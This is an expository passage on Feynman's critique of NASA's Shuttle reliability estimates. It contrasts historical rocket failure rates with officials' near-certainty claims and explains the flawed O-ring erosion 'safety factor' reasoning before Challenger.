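A rough estimate from the record of earlier rockets would have served NASA better. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that mature rockets might fail 1 time in 50, or slightly less than 1 in 100 with great care, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew. For flights with astronauts, they wrote, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and they preferred engineering judgment to numerical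 probability. Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights by the time it retired the fleet in 2011. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right.

Refusing to calculate therefore didn't protect NASA from a bad number. But Feynman doesn't report that anyone approved a launch because of the 1 in 100,000 figure. He describes a different calculation that officials used to judge Challenger's last flight safe. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded the booster rockets' rubber sealing rings to a depth of a third of their radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. But the designers hadn't intended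 the rings to erode at all, and the formula for predicting the erosion came from a curve that missed some of the data points it was fitted to by a factor of two.
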